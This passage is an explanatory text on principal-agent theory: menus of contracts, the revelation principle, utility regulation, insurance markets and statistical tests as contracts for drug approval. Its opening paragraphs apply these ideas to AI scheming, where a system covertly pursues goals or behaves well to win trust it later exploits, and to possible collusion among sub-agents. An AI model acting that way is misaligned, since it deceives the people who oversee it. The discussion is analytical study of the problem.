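They apply this to scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its principal does not share. A system that misbehaves now and hides it is a case of moral hazard. One that behaves well to win trust it can exploit later is a case of adverse selection, because it misrepresents its type. They consider safety researchers' terms for these cases, "covert subversion" and "deferred subversion", unnecessary. But a system that waits for its chance still has to take a hidden action later, so the economic terms do not cleanly separate the two cases.

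The argument describes the problem better than it shows how to solve it. Rauba and colleagues concede that "contract" is ill-defined for an AI system and suggest treating deployment as the moment of agreement. But a sub-agent usually cannot decline deployment for a better offer, so the participation constraint has no obvious meaning. The incentive constraint requires knowing the agent's preferences. Rauba and colleagues reply that self-interest is a better assumption for AI than for people because developers train models to optimise objectives. Malenfant's results support this for Sol and Nemotron but not for Fable, which often acted against its stated interest despite having the same payoffs.

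Developers also have options that employers lack. They can retrain a sub-agent or replay the same situation with one action changed, as Malenfant did. When the reward is only a score used in training, they don't have to balance a budget, so they can credit every sub-agent with the full value of the team's result, which partners dividing real income cannot do. Holmström's limit applies again if the sub-agents must divide something scarce, such as computing time. Rauba and colleagues propose tournaments and reputation systems as subjects for research, but they report no experiments, so their paper doesn't show whether AI agents would compete as intended or collude.

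## Hidden information: menus that make agents reveal what they know

A seller usually knows his own costs before a buyer makes him an offer. Suppose q units of a material are worth 10q − q²/2 to the buyer, so each additional unit is worth less to her than the last. The seller's cost is either 1 or 2 per unit. He knows which, but the buyer thinks the two are equally likely.

If the buyer knew the seller's cost, she would buy until one more unit was worth only what it cost to make. After q units, another is worth 10 − q to her, so she would buy 9 units from a low-cost seller, who makes each for 1, and 8 from a high-cost seller, who makes each for 2. She would pay just enough to cover the seller's costs, 9 or 16, and keep a surplus of 40.5 or 32. With the two types equally likely, her surplus averages 36.25.

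She cannot get this result by offering both contracts and letting the seller choose. A low-cost seller earns nothing by supplying 9 units for 9, but he earns 8 by supplying 8 units for 16. Both types therefore choose the second contract, and she keeps 32. She could try to do better by adding more contracts, haggling over several rounds or questioning him about his costs, but there are endless schemes of this kind and she cannot try them all.

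### The revelation principle

The revelation principle makes the search for the best scheme manageable. The principal can achieve the outcome of any scheme by asking the agent to report his type, under rules that make the truth his best answer.

To prove this, take any scheme in which the agent sends a message m, which might be a word, a form or a whole course of haggling, and receives a quantity q(m) and a payment t(m). Let m*(θ) be the best message for an agent of type θ. Suppose the principal instead asks the agent for his type and, if he answers θ, gives him q(m*(θ)) and t(m*(θ)). An agent of type θ who falsely answers θ′ gets what he would have got by sending m*(θ′) under the old scheme. He could have sent that message then, but he did at least as well with m*(θ). He therefore has no reason to lie, and every type gets the same quantity and payment as before.

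With two possible costs, the buyer therefore needs at most two contracts. She doesn't have to ask the seller his cost, because he reports it by choosing from the menu.

### The best menu for two types

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the low and high unit costs, Δ the difference between them, ν the probability of the low cost and V(q) the buyer's value for q units. She offers q₁ units for t₁ and q₂ units for t₂. The seller's profit from the contract meant for him is U₁ = t₁ − θ₁q₁ if his cost is low and U₂ = t₂ − θ₂q₂ if it is high. A low-cost seller who takes the other contract saves Δ on every unit compared with a high-cost seller, so he earns U₂ + Δq₂. A high-cost seller who takes the wrong contract earns U₁ − Δq₁. The menu must satisfy two incentive constraints and two participation constraints:

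U₁ ≥ U₂ + Δq₂

U₂ ≥ U₁ − Δq₁

U₁ ≥ 0

U₂ ≥ 0.

Only the first and last of these constraints bind. Together they imply the third, since a low-cost seller can always earn at least Δq₂ by pretending to have high costs. The buyer can lower t₂ until U₂ = 0 and then lower t₁ until U₁ = Δq₂. The second constraint then requires only that q₁ be at least q₂. In *Module 3*, a set of lecture notes on natural monopolies, Georgiadis uses the same steps for a regulated firm.

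The low-cost seller therefore earns an information rent of Δq₂, which depends on how much the buyer would purchase from a high-cost seller. Her expected payoff is

ν[V(q₁) − θ₁q₁ − Δq₂] + (1 − ν)[V(q₂) − θ₂q₂].

Changing q₁ does not affect the rent, so she buys the efficient quantity from the low-cost seller, where V′(q₁) = θ₁. Raising q₂ creates value when costs are high but increases the rent when they are low. The best choice satisfies

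V′(q₂) = θ₂ + Δν/(1 − ν).

In the example, this gives 10 − q₂ = 3, so she buys 7 units from a high-cost seller and pays him 14. She pays a low-cost seller 16 for 9 units, which covers his cost of 9 and leaves him a rent of 7. The seller's profit from each choice is:

| | 9 units for 16 | 7 units for 14 | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1 per unit | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Cost of 2 per unit | −2 | 0 | 0 |

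The two contracts satisfy all four constraints. The low-cost seller is indifferent between them and, by the usual convention, takes the one meant for him, which he strictly prefers to refusing. The high-cost seller would lose 2 on the larger order and break even on the smaller one, so he accepts the smaller one.

The buyer keeps 33.5 when costs are low and 31.5 when they are high, or 32.5 on average, which is 3.75 less than with full information. Of that difference, 3.5 goes to the seller as rent, and 0.25 is lost because a high-cost seller supplies 7 units instead of 8. If the buyer bought 8 units from the high-cost seller, she would have to pay the low-cost seller 17, and her average payoff would fall to 32.25. The eighth unit is worth 0.5 more than it costs a high-cost seller to make, but buying it would add 1 to the low-cost seller's rent.

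She cuts q₂ further when low costs are more likely, because she is more likely to have to pay the rent. If the probability of low costs were 0.8, she would buy only 4 units from a high-cost seller. If it were 8/9 or more, she would buy nothing from him and would offer only 9 units for a total price of 9.

The rent also depends on when the parties sign. If they sign before the seller learns his cost, and he is risk neutral, the buyer can offer 9 units for 13 or 8 units for 12. He will earn 4 if his cost turns out to be low and lose 4 if it turns out to be high, so he breaks even on average and she keeps the full 36.25. This works only if a court can hold him to the contract when he is losing money, which limited liability would rule out.

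### Commitment and free reports

The revelation principle assumes that the principal can commit to her menu. Once the seller has chosen 7 units for 14, the buyer knows that his cost is 2. An eighth unit is worth 2.5 to her, so both could gain if she bought it. But if sellers expect her to pay 2 for an eighth unit, a low-cost seller will also choose the smaller order, because 8 units for 16 would earn him 8 instead of the 7 he would earn from the larger order. He also has reason to hide his cost if they will trade again, since a buyer who has learned that it is 1 will want to pay only 9 for the next 9 units.

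The proof also assumes that any type can make any report at no cost. Suppose high-cost sellers have invoices that prove their costs, and a low-cost seller would have to spend 3 to forge them. If the buyer demands invoices with the smaller order, pretending earns the low-cost seller only 4, so she can pay him 13 for 9 units instead of 16, which no scheme that relied on his word alone could match. Statistical contracts extend this idea by making agents pay to produce evidence for a principal who may have no prior about their types.

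### Many types

With many possible costs, cutting the quantity for one type reduces the rent of every type with lower costs. Suppose the seller's cost per unit, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2. A proportion θ − 1 of sellers then have costs below θ, and the buyer's condition becomes 10 − q = θ + (θ − 1), so q = 11 − 2θ. At costs of 1, 1.5 and 2, she buys 9, 8 and 7 units, while the efficient quantities are 9, 8.5 and 8. The seller's rent is 8 at a cost of 1, 3.75 at 1.5 and zero at 2. The buyer can offer these terms as a price list, with 14 for 7 units, 15.75 for 8, 17 for 9 and suitable prices for quantities in between.

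This calculation treats each cost separately, and for some cost distributions it has the buyer purchasing more from a higher-cost seller than from a lower-cost one. No menu can achieve that, because incentive compatibility requires that quantity not rise with cost. In these cases the buyer must offer the same contract to sellers across a range of costs.

Carroll derives the matching result for a seller who doesn't know how much his customers value quality. The customer who values it most gets the efficient quality and everyone else gets too little. He traces the idea to Jules Dupuit, a nineteenth-century engineer, who argued that railways left third-class carriages without roofs to stop people who could afford second class from travelling third. The roofs would have cost little. Dupuit thought companies made first class too luxurious for the same reason. Carroll's model does not support that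 part, because the seller doesn't need to deter poor passengers from buying the expensive seats.

### Regulating a firm with unknown costs

Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, applied this reasoning to public utilities. The regulator commits to a price and subsidy for each cost the firm might report, then asks the firm for its costs. She chooses these prices and subsidies to maximise a weighted sum of consumers' surplus and the firm's profit.

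Armstrong and Sappington, in *Toward a Synthesis of Models of Regulatory Policy Design with Limited Information*, set out a version in which the firm has two possible costs and the regulator values a unit of profit less than a unit of consumers' surplus. If only the marginal cost is unknown, a low-cost firm charges its marginal cost and earns a rent, while a high-cost firm charges more than its marginal cost and earns none. If the buyer in the example stands for all consumers, demand at price p is 10 − p. When the regulator gives profit no weight, the high-cost firm charges 3 and sells 7 units, as before. When profit counts half as much as consumers' surplus, the price falls to 2.5. As the two weights become equal, the regulator cares less about the rent, which is only a transfer from consumers to the firm, so the price approaches the marginal cost of 2.

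The results can change completely if the firm knows something else. Armstrong and Sappington consider a firm whose fixed cost is high when its marginal cost is low, perhaps because it has bought better equipment. Suppose the low-cost technology in the example has a fixed cost of 8.5 and the other has none. The regulator can offer 17.5 for 9 units or 16 for 8, which would just cover the costs of a firm with the better equipment and a firm without it, respectively. A firm with the equipment would lose 0.5 by claiming not to have it, because the payment would no longer fully cover its fixed cost. A firm without the equipment would also lose 0.5 by claiming to have it. The regulator therefore gets the full-information outcome and the firm earns no rent. In this example, that happens whenever the fixed costs differ by between 8 and 9.

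They also consider a firm that knows more than the regulator about demand. If the firm's marginal cost is constant or rises with output, the regulator can again set the ideal prices without leaving the firm a rent. If marginal cost falls with output, then under their assumptions she does best to set one price whatever the firm reports.

Regulators can often see a firm's accounts, and in Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's 1986 model, as Georgiadis presents it, the regulator observes the firm's cost but not how much of it is due to poor technology and how much to lack of effort. The cost is θ − e, where a higher θ means worse technology and e is effort to reduce the cost, which costs the firm e²/2. An effort of 1 is efficient for every firm. If θ takes two equally likely values that differ by 0.5, the regulator asks the firm with worse technology for an effort of only 0.5. This reduces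 the rent of the firm with better technology from 0.375 to 0.125, because pretending to have worse technology would now save it less effort. The regulator distorts costs rather than prices, which Armstrong and Sappington note are equal to the marginal cost the firm actually achieves.

All these schemes let the regulator pay the firm. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, assume the regulator cannot make such payments and give conditions under which the best policy is a price cap. The cap can be low enough that firms with the highest costs shut down.

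### When insurers compete

Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976) that competing principals can undermine each other's menus. In their model, each insurer offers one policy, and a set of policies is an equilibrium if none loses money and no new policy could make a profit.

The roof example from the first section shows how this works. Damage costs 10,000 dollars and has a yearly probability of 1 per cent for a sound roof and 5 per cent for a weak one. Suppose owners' risk aversion follows the earlier formula, with r = 0.0001. Going without insurance is then as bad as a certain yearly loss of about 150 dollars for the owner of a sound roof and about 738 dollars for the owner of a weak one.

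If half the roofs are weak, the market settles on two policies. One covers all damage for 500 dollars, and the other covers about 29 per cent of it for 29 dollars. Each price equals the average claim of the owners who choose that policy. The owner of a weak roof buys full cover because the small policy, counting the damage and risk she would still bear, is as bad for her as losing about 504 dollars. The owner of a sound roof buys the small policy, which is as bad for her as losing 125 dollars. No insurer can offer her full cover for 100 dollars, because owners of weak roofs would buy it too. She is therefore worse off because weak roofs exist, and their owners gain nothing from her loss.

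Now suppose that only 5 per cent of roofs are weak. Full cover for everyone would cost an average of 120 dollars, so an insurer could offer it for 122 and draw both groups away from their separate policies. But this offer would not last either. A rival could cover 90 per cent of damage for 110 dollars. Owners of sound roofs would switch, since the new policy costs them the equivalent of 120.5 dollars, while owners of weak roofs would stay. The rival would make 20 dollars on each policy, and the first insurer would be left with the owners of weak roofs, who each pay 122 dollars and cost it an average of 500.

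A rival can always lure the low risks away from a shared policy in this way, so a shared policy is never an equilibrium. If fewer than about 7 per cent of roofs are weak in this example, the two separate policies are not an equilibrium either, so the model has none, even though nearly everyone is alike. This does not show that real insurance markets would collapse. Charles Wilson and John Riley later restored an equilibrium by assuming that insurers consider how rivals will respond before making an offer. In Wilson's version a shared policy can survive, while in Riley's the insurers sell the two groups separate policies.

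### Why a menu can shrink to one contract

Many agents know something before they sign and also take hidden actions afterwards. Luck plays no part in Laffont and Tirole's model, so it is really a hidden-information problem, like that of the worker whose effort determines output exactly. When results are noisy, the principal has to handle both problems together. Georgiadis reports that Hector Chade and Jeroen Swinkels (2022) found conditions under which the principal can treat them separately. The principal then offers a menu of contracts that each tie pay to results, and each type of agent picks the one designed for it.

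Gottlieb and Moreira (2022), in *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard*, found that the best menu often contains only one contract if agents are risk neutral and have limited liability. Suppose the homeowner faces one of two roofers and cannot tell which. The first is the roofer from the earlier examples, whose careful work costs him 200 dollars and raises the chance of a dry winter from 0.2 to 0.8. The second is identical except that his careful work raises the chance to 0.74. She offers a choice between a contract that pays 400 dollars for a dry winter and a safer one that pays 60 dollars whatever happens, plus 200 for a dry winter.

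The first roofer takes the contract with the 400-dollar bonus and works carefully. The second would net 96 dollars on average by doing the same, but he nets 100 by taking the safer contract and sealing the crack. A dry winter is worth 1,000 dollars to the homeowner. Under the safer contract, the second roofer's work is worth 200 dollars to her on average and she pays him 100, which leaves her 100. If she withdraws that contract, he takes the other one and works carefully. His work is then worth 740 dollars to her on average and she pays him an average of 296, which leaves her 444.

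Removing contracts from the menu helps the principal in two ways. First, a risk-neutral agent always picks the contract that pays him most for the effort he plans to make, so offering fewer contracts can only reduce what she pays for any given effort. Second, keeping only the contract with the largest bonus encourages the most effort, which benefits her as long as the bonus is less than the value of success. No agent refuses this contract, because limited liability lets him accept it, do nothing and lose nothing. Gottlieb and Moreira prove that, with two outcomes, the best mechanism pays every type the same bonus for success and nothing for failure.

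The result depends on effort being hidden. In one of their examples, high effort costs 1 for type A and succeeds with probability 2/3, while for type B it costs 2/3 and succeeds with probability 1/3. If the principal can see effort, she pays A 3/2 for a success and B a flat 2/3, provided they work hard. On average, each contract just covers the costs of its intended type, and neither type wants the other's contract. If she cannot see effort, both would take the flat payment and do nothing.

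With more than two outcomes, the result requires all types to agree on which contracts give stronger incentives. Gottlieb and Moreira call this condition multiplicative separability and show that the result can fail without it. Suppose there are three outcomes and two types. Effort costs either type 1/2 and raises the probability of one outcome, different for each type, from 1/4 to 1/2. A menu that lets each agent choose to be paid 2 for the outcome his effort makes more likely costs the principal 1 on average. A single contract would have to pay 2 for both of these outcomes, which would cost her 1.5 on average.

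Risk aversion also weakens the case for a single contract, because contracts with small bonuses expose cautious agents to less risk. But in *Simultaneous Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, Gottlieb and Moreira (2011) allowed for risk aversion and two levels of effort and found that the number of contracts could still be small. Hidden effort lets a capable agent shirk and pass for a less capable one working hard. Each extra contract gives agents more ways to do this, so the principal has to leave them larger rents.

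These results may help explain why menus are rare in procurement, despite their importance in the theory. The 2022 paper cites evidence that most engineering and construction contracts pay some version of either a fixed price or the contractor's cost plus a fee. A competing explanation is that elaborate menus are not worth the trouble. The same paper reports calculations in Laffont and Tirole's framework, where a pair of simple contracts can achieve about three quarters of the available surplus when costs are uniformly distributed.

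### Car insurance and consumer loans

Rothschild and Stiglitz's model predicts that if drivers know their own risks better than insurers do, those with more cover will have more accidents. In *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets* (2000), Pierre-André Chiappori and Bernard Salanié looked for this pattern in more than 20,000 French car insurance contracts from 1989, all held by drivers who had been licensed for at most about three years. Insurers had little driving history for these customers, so any private knowledge should have mattered most among them.

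The law required every driver to insure against harm to others, and some also bought cover for their own cars. Chiappori and Salanié estimated two equations, one for whether a driver bought the extra cover and one for whether he caused an accident, with 55 control variables for what the insurer knew. They tested whether the parts the equations left unexplained were correlated. They also divided drivers into 128 groups with similar characteristics and tested for a relationship between extra cover and accidents within each group. They found no significant correlation with either method.

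A positive correlation would not have shown which problem was present, because having more cover might also make drivers less careful. Finding no correlation is evidence against both problems, but private information could still exist if its effects cancel out. David de Meza and David Webb argued in 2001 that cautious people may both buy more insurance and drive more safely.

In *Observing Unobservables* (2009), Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman described an experiment that separated the two problems. A South African lender sent about 58,000 letters to former clients with randomly chosen interest rates. Some of those who agreed to borrow then learned they would pay a lower rate than the letter had offered. The lender also surprised a random group with a promise of cheap future loans if they repaid on time.

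Suppose two groups of borrowers both pay 7 per cent a month, but one group answered a letter offering 9 per cent and the other a letter offering 7. Any difference in their default rates must come from who was willing to borrow at each offered rate, which is hidden information. Now suppose both groups answered a letter offering 9 per cent, but one ended up paying 7. The same kind of people accepted the offer, so any difference in default must come from the terms of the loan. This second comparison does not isolate effort, because lower payments are also easier to afford. Promising cheap future loans comes closer, because it rewards repayment without changing what the borrower currently owes.

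Among about 4,300 borrowers, Karlan and Zinman found strong evidence of hidden action and weaker evidence of hidden information. They roughly estimated that hidden action caused 13 to 21 per cent of defaults. All the borrowers were former clients whose repayment records the lender already had, so hidden information may matter more among people new to a lender.

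## Statistical tests as contracts

The buyer in the last section knew that half of all sellers had low costs. A drug regulator may have no such prior, so she relies on evidence that companies pay to produce.

The usual evidence is a hypothesis test. A company gives its drug to some patients and a placebo to others, then compares the results. The null hypothesis, which the company has to overturn, is that the drug does no good. Patients vary, so a useless drug sometimes looks effective by luck. The false-positive rate is the probability that a useless drug passes the test, and power is the probability that a useful one does. A stricter test lowers both. Statisticians often report a p-value, the probability that a useless drug would do at least as well as this one did, and pass the drug if the p-value falls below a threshold such as 0.05.

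*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, the 2022 paper by Stephen Bates, Michael Jordan, Michael Sklar and Jake Soloff, opens with a trial that costs 10 million dollars and has a false-positive rate of 5 per cent and power of 80 per cent. Suppose each company knows whether its drug works. If approval is worth 100 million dollars, a company with a useless drug would lose an average of 5 million dollars by running the trial (0.05 × 100 million − 10 million = −5 million). Only companies with effective drugs therefore run trials, so every approved drug works.

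If approval is worth 1 billion dollars, the same company expects a profit of 0.05 × 1,000 − 10 = 40 million dollars and runs the trial. Suppose there are 20 useless drugs for every useful one. For each useful drug that companies test, an average of 20 × 0.05 = 1 useless drug and 0.8 useful drugs win approval, so 56 per cent of approved drugs are useless. The test is as accurate as before, but the larger prize makes it profitable to test useless drugs. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5 per cent would bring the expected profit from a useless drug back to −5 million dollars, so the company would not run the trial.

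### Rewards as bets against the null hypothesis

In the protocol that Bates and colleagues propose, the regulator first publishes a menu of non-negative reward functions. A company that takes part picks a function f from the menu, pays C for a trial and obtains data Z. It then receives a licence to earn a profit of up to f(Z). The regulator decides in advance which types of drug count as useless.

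A contract is incentive-aligned if it meets the guarantee from the first section, E[f(Z)] ≤ C, for every useless type of drug and every f on the menu.

An e-value is a nonnegative function of the data whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. A menu is incentive-aligned if and only if f/C is an e-value for every f on it. To prove this, suppose first that f/C is an e-value. A company with a useless drug then expects a profit of

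E[f(Z)] − C = C(E[f(Z)/C] − 1) ≤ 0.

Conversely, if no useless drug is profitable on average, f/C has an average of at most 1 for every useless type. Since f/C is also nonnegative, it is an e-value. The two definitions differ only by the factor C, so a regulator can build contracts from the many e-values that statisticians have already devised.

A 5 per cent test becomes an e-value if a pass scores 20 and a failure scores 0, because the average score for a useless drug is then 0.05 × 20 = 1. In the example, this corresponds to a licence for 200 million dollars after a pass. The likelihood ratio is also an e-value. A pass is 0.8/0.05 = 16 times as probable for a useful drug as for a useless one, and a failure is 0.2/0.95 ≈ 0.21 times as probable, so the average ratio for a useless drug is 0.05 × 16 + 0.95 × (0.2/0.95) = 1.

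An e-value works like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the null is true, the expected payout is at most one dollar, so a large payout is evidence against the null. Drug companies that dislike risk will refuse such a bet when they know their drug is useless, although some with useful drugs may refuse it too.

### What the worst-case guarantee is worth

Suppose approving a useful drug gives the regulator a limited benefit and any licence for a useless drug does harm. Bates and colleagues prove that a menu gives her the best worst-case outcome if and only if it is incentive-aligned.

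If every drug is useless, no menu can bring the principal a positive benefit, so no menu can guarantee her more than zero. An incentive-aligned menu guarantees at least zero because the owners of useless drugs stay out. Under any other menu, the owner of some useless drug expects to profit and takes part. If such drugs are common enough, their harm outweighs the limited benefit from useful ones, and the principal's benefit falls below zero.

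This guarantee is weak by itself, because a regulator who approves nothing also gets zero. Insisting on it can also be too cautious. Bates and colleagues use published estimates in which approving a useful drug for a severe disease does ten times as much good as approving a useless one does harm. Suppose approval is worth 1 billion dollars and there are 20 useless drugs per useful one. For each useful drug, the 5 per cent test then does 0.8 × 10 = 8 units of good and 20 × 0.05 = 1 unit of harm, a net gain of 7. A 1 per cent test would keep useless drugs out, because their makers would only just earn back the cost of a trial. But if the trial result is normally distributed, this test approves only about 56 per cent of useful drugs, and the gain is 5.6. The 5 per cent test is better unless there are more than about 47 useless drugs per useful one. For a mild disease, where the estimated ratio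 of good to harm is 4/7, the 5 per cent test does more harm than good even at 20 to 1.

A regulator who knows roughly how many useless drugs it would receive from companies may therefore do better with a test that lets some of those drugs make a profit. In 2019, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat recommended false-positive rates of 1 to 30 per cent, depending on the disease. Bates and colleagues object that this analysis leaves out how a looser standard affects companies' choice of drugs to test.

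Among incentive-aligned menus, the largest is best for the regulator if her benefit from a useful drug is linear in the licence, a + bL with b at least zero. Only companies with useful drugs take part, and each picks the function that gives it the largest average licence. That choice also gives the regulator the largest average benefit, so adding options can only help her. The company can propose a reward function, and she can check that no useless drug would earn more than C from it on average, so she does not have to list every e-value.

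Bates and colleagues defend linearity by arguing that a more effective drug should sell more. But a company can also increase its profit by charging more, without curing more people. Without linearity, the largest menu still attracts the most companies with useful drugs and gives them the largest average licences, but it may not be best for the regulator.

### The C/R rule

Suppose the company can earn at most R from its drug, however generous its licence. Write p₀(z) and p₁(z) for the probability of data z when the drug is useless and when it works. The company wants to maximise its average profit, Σ p₁(z) f(z), but the menu requires

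Σ p₀(z) f(z) ≤ C.

A dollar of licence after data z uses p₀(z) of this budget and adds p₁(z) to the company's average profit. The company therefore gets most for its budget where the likelihood ratio p₁(z)/p₀(z) is highest. It raises the licence there to R, beyond which a larger licence is worth nothing, then moves to the data with the next highest ratio, and continues until it has used the whole budget. The result is a licence of R when the likelihood ratio exceeds a cut-off and nothing otherwise. This is the Neyman–Pearson test. A useless drug earns R × P(pass) on average, and this must equal C, so the false-positive rate is

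P(pass | useless) = C/R.

The regulator does not need to know R. For a 10 million dollar trial, it can let the company choose between a 10 per cent test with a licence to earn up to 100 million dollars, a 5 per cent test with a limit of 200 million, and a 1 per cent test with a limit of 1 billion. If the trial result is normally distributed, the tests have power of about 89, 80 and 56 per cent, respectively. A company that could earn 1 billion dollars expects to earn an average of 89, 160 or 564 million under these options, so it chooses the strictest test. A company that could earn only 100 million chooses the loosest.

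This depends on the regulator being able to cap what a company earns after approval. If she can't, every company will ask for the loosest test, and she will have to estimate R herself.

Tetenov found the threshold first. In a 2012 talk, *Statistical hypothesis testing and private information*, he considered companies that know something about their drugs, pay for their own data and profit from approval even if the drug does harm. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) shows that the regulator can keep out undesirable companies by committing to a test whose false-positive rate equals the cost of the trial divided by the company's benefit from approval. For an average Phase III trial, the large trial that usually precedes approval, he puts this rate at about 15 per cent, much higher than in conventional tests. Bates and colleagues added rewards that vary with the strength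 of the evidence, and a menu for a regulator who does not know the benefit.

### Would a placebo be worth testing?

Bates and colleagues apply the rule to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by calculating what a company could expect to earn from submitting a placebo. They simplify the agency's practice to three protocols. The standard protocol requires success in two trials, and a placebo has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing each one. The modernised protocol requires one trial with a stricter threshold. The accelerated protocol requires success in either of two trials. They assume Phase III costs a total of 50 million dollars. The last column shows the profit at which submitting a placebo breaks even.

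| Protocol | Chance that a placebo passes | Average gain if approval is worth $1 billion | If worth $10 billion | If worth $100 billion | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million | $80 billion |
| Modernised | 0.5% | −$45 million | 0 | $450 million | $10 billion |
| Accelerated | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion | About $1 billion |

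They take 1 to 10 billion dollars as typical of approved drugs, and on that assumption the standard protocol deters placebos except in the most extreme cases. The accelerated protocol is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency did approve aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after one trial with a significant result and one without.

The cost figure is deliberately low. Other estimates put average Phase III costs at more than 250 million dollars, which would raise each break-even value at least fivefold. But a company that knew its drug was useless would choose small, cheap trials, where chance also has more effect on the results. The table also omits other deterrents. Insurers may refuse to pay much for a drug with marginal evidence, patients may sue, and the company's reputation may suffer.

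The FDA has since changed its default. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026), two of the agency's leaders, announced that one trial would normally be enough when combined with confirmatory evidence, for example from the biology of the disease or from similar drugs. According to Mondaq's *FDA Announces A Single Pivotal Trial As The New Default Standard*, dropping the second trial raises an inert drug's chance of passing from 6 in 10,000 to 250 in 10,000. If the trial cost 50 million dollars and there were no other checks, a company testing a placebo would break even on average if approval were worth 2 billion dollars, and gain 200 million if it were worth 10 billion. To remove that gain, the confirmatory evidence would have to rule out four out of five placebos that passed the trial.

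The FDA's practice may change less than its rule. In the five years before the announcement, about 60 per cent of first-of-a-kind drugs won approval on a single study, The Independent reported in *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026). Janet Woodcock, a former head of the FDA's drug centre, told reporters that the policy would mainly affect drugs for common diseases. These drugs can have very large markets, where the C/R rule calls for the strictest tests. But one consultant quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* expects the agency to keep asking for two trials in such cases.

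A calculation in The Cancer Letter also includes the cost of the earlier, smaller Phase II trials. Out of 400 ineffective drugs, 360 fail in Phase II at a cost of 5 million dollars each, 40 go on to Phase III at 22 million each, and one reaches the market. The total is about 2.7 billion dollars, three times the cost of the Phase III trials alone. This total matters to a company deciding whether to start developing useless drugs. A company whose useless drug has already had a lucky Phase II result cannot recover what it has spent, so only the cost of Phase III affects its next decision.

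### Companies that are unsure about their drugs

Few companies know for certain that a drug is useless. Suppose a company thinks its drug works with probability h, and the test has a false-positive rate of α = C/R and power β. Its expected profit from a trial is

R[(1 − h)α + hβ] − C = hR(β − α),

which is positive for any h above zero. When approval is worth 1 billion dollars and the trial costs 10 million, a company that gives its drug a 2 per cent chance of working expects to gain about 11 million from the 1 per cent test. If such companies judge their chances correctly, about 47 per cent of the drugs they get approved will be useless.

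The regulator could keep them out by setting the false-positive rate at about 0.25 per cent, but this would reduce the power of the test to 37 per cent. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that the standard might need to be stricter in a more realistic model. They see incentive alignment as a minimum, since companies have a nearly endless supply of abandoned drugs they could test if the standard were lax.

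A single standard is inefficient when companies hold different beliefs about their drugs, because the regulator would like to give more promising drugs an easier test. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) shows that she can do this without knowing which drugs are promising, by offering a menu of contracts. Each contract specifies a threshold, a reward for approval and a cost of entry.

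In one of their examples, the regulator wants at most a quarter of approved drugs to be useless. For a company whose drug has an 80 per cent chance of being useless, this requires a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent. If approval is worth 100 million dollars, the company breaks even at an entry cost of 1.3 million. Now add a second company whose drug has a 50 per cent chance of being useless. The regulator can allow it a false-positive rate of 17.5 per cent and still meet her target. If she charges 30 million dollars for the easier test, the companies' expected profits are:

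| Chance that the drug is useless | Strict test, costing $1.3 million | Easy test, costing $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.4 million | $5.0 million |
| 80% | 0 | −$5.5 million |

Each company picks the test designed for it. A useful drug passes the easy test 53 per cent of the time and the strict test 5 per cent of the time, so the regulator misses far fewer useful drugs from the more promising company.

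A company's expected profit from any one contract falls in a straight line as its drug becomes more likely to be useless. Each company picks the contract whose line is highest at its own probability, and the highest points of these lines form a convex curve. Shi and colleagues prove that the regulator can also work backwards, designing a menu from the thresholds she wants and any falling, strictly convex curve that does not go below zero, provided that less promising drugs never get an easier test. The slope of the curve at each probability then determines the reward, and its height determines the cost. She can make the curve almost straight, so that the menu costs her barely more than a single contract.

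The regulator loses some of this freedom if the market fixes the reward, as it does for drugs. Only one menu then separates the companies, and it may not work for the most promising ones. In an example with a weak treatment effect, it can separate only companies whose drugs have at least a 33 per cent chance of being useless. The regulator could require a deposit or extra trials to charge different entry costs. She also has to know the power of the test, which depends on how well a useful drug works.

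### Claims about the size of an effect

A buyer may also want a company to say how well its product works. Ramdas considers a product whose measured effect is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The product is useful if μ is positive. σ is a nuisance parameter, which affects the data but not whether the product is useful.

Suppose σ is known to be 1, and a company that claims an effect of m is paid the cost of the experiment times the likelihood ratio between m and zero. If the true effect is μ, the company's average payment is exp(mμ) times the cost. A company with a true effect of 1 would receive 2.7 times the cost if it told the truth and 20 times the cost if it claimed an effect of 3. The contract still keeps useless products out, but every company with a useful product gains by exaggerating.

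Letting the company report its own σ creates a worse problem. If a company with a useless product claims an effect of 1 and a σ of 0.8 when the true σ is 1, it receives 1.55 times its cost on average. The payment is no longer an e-value, because understating the noise makes a lucky result look like stronger evidence than it is.

Ramdas solves both problems by paying the cost of the experiment multiplied by

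1 + η[exp(−(x − m)²/2a) − exp(−x²/2a)],

where x is the result, and the principal chooses a above zero and η between 0 and 1. The payment is higher when the result is close to the claim and lower when it is close to zero. The true effect is the best claim whatever the standard deviation, so the company does not even need to know σ. A useless product loses money because its mean is closer to zero than to any positive claim.

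The payment never exceeds 1 + η times the cost, so an honest company earns little. With a true effect of 1, a standard deviation of 1, a = 1 and η = 0.9, its average profit is about 14 per cent of the cost. Ramdas therefore adds a second reward that depends on how many observations are positive. This reward does not depend on the claim, so it can grow as evidence accumulates without giving the company a reason to exaggerate.

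### Trials that can stop early

If a company checks a fixed 5 per cent test after every patient and stops as soon as the drug passes, it will eventually get a useless drug through, provided it can keep recruiting. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) design contracts that are unprofitable for a company with a useless drug, no matter when it stops the trial.

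If the regulator pays only at the end, the reward divided by the cost must be an e-process. This is a running measure of evidence whose average value at stopping, under the null hypothesis, is at most 1 for every stopping rule that uses only the data so far.

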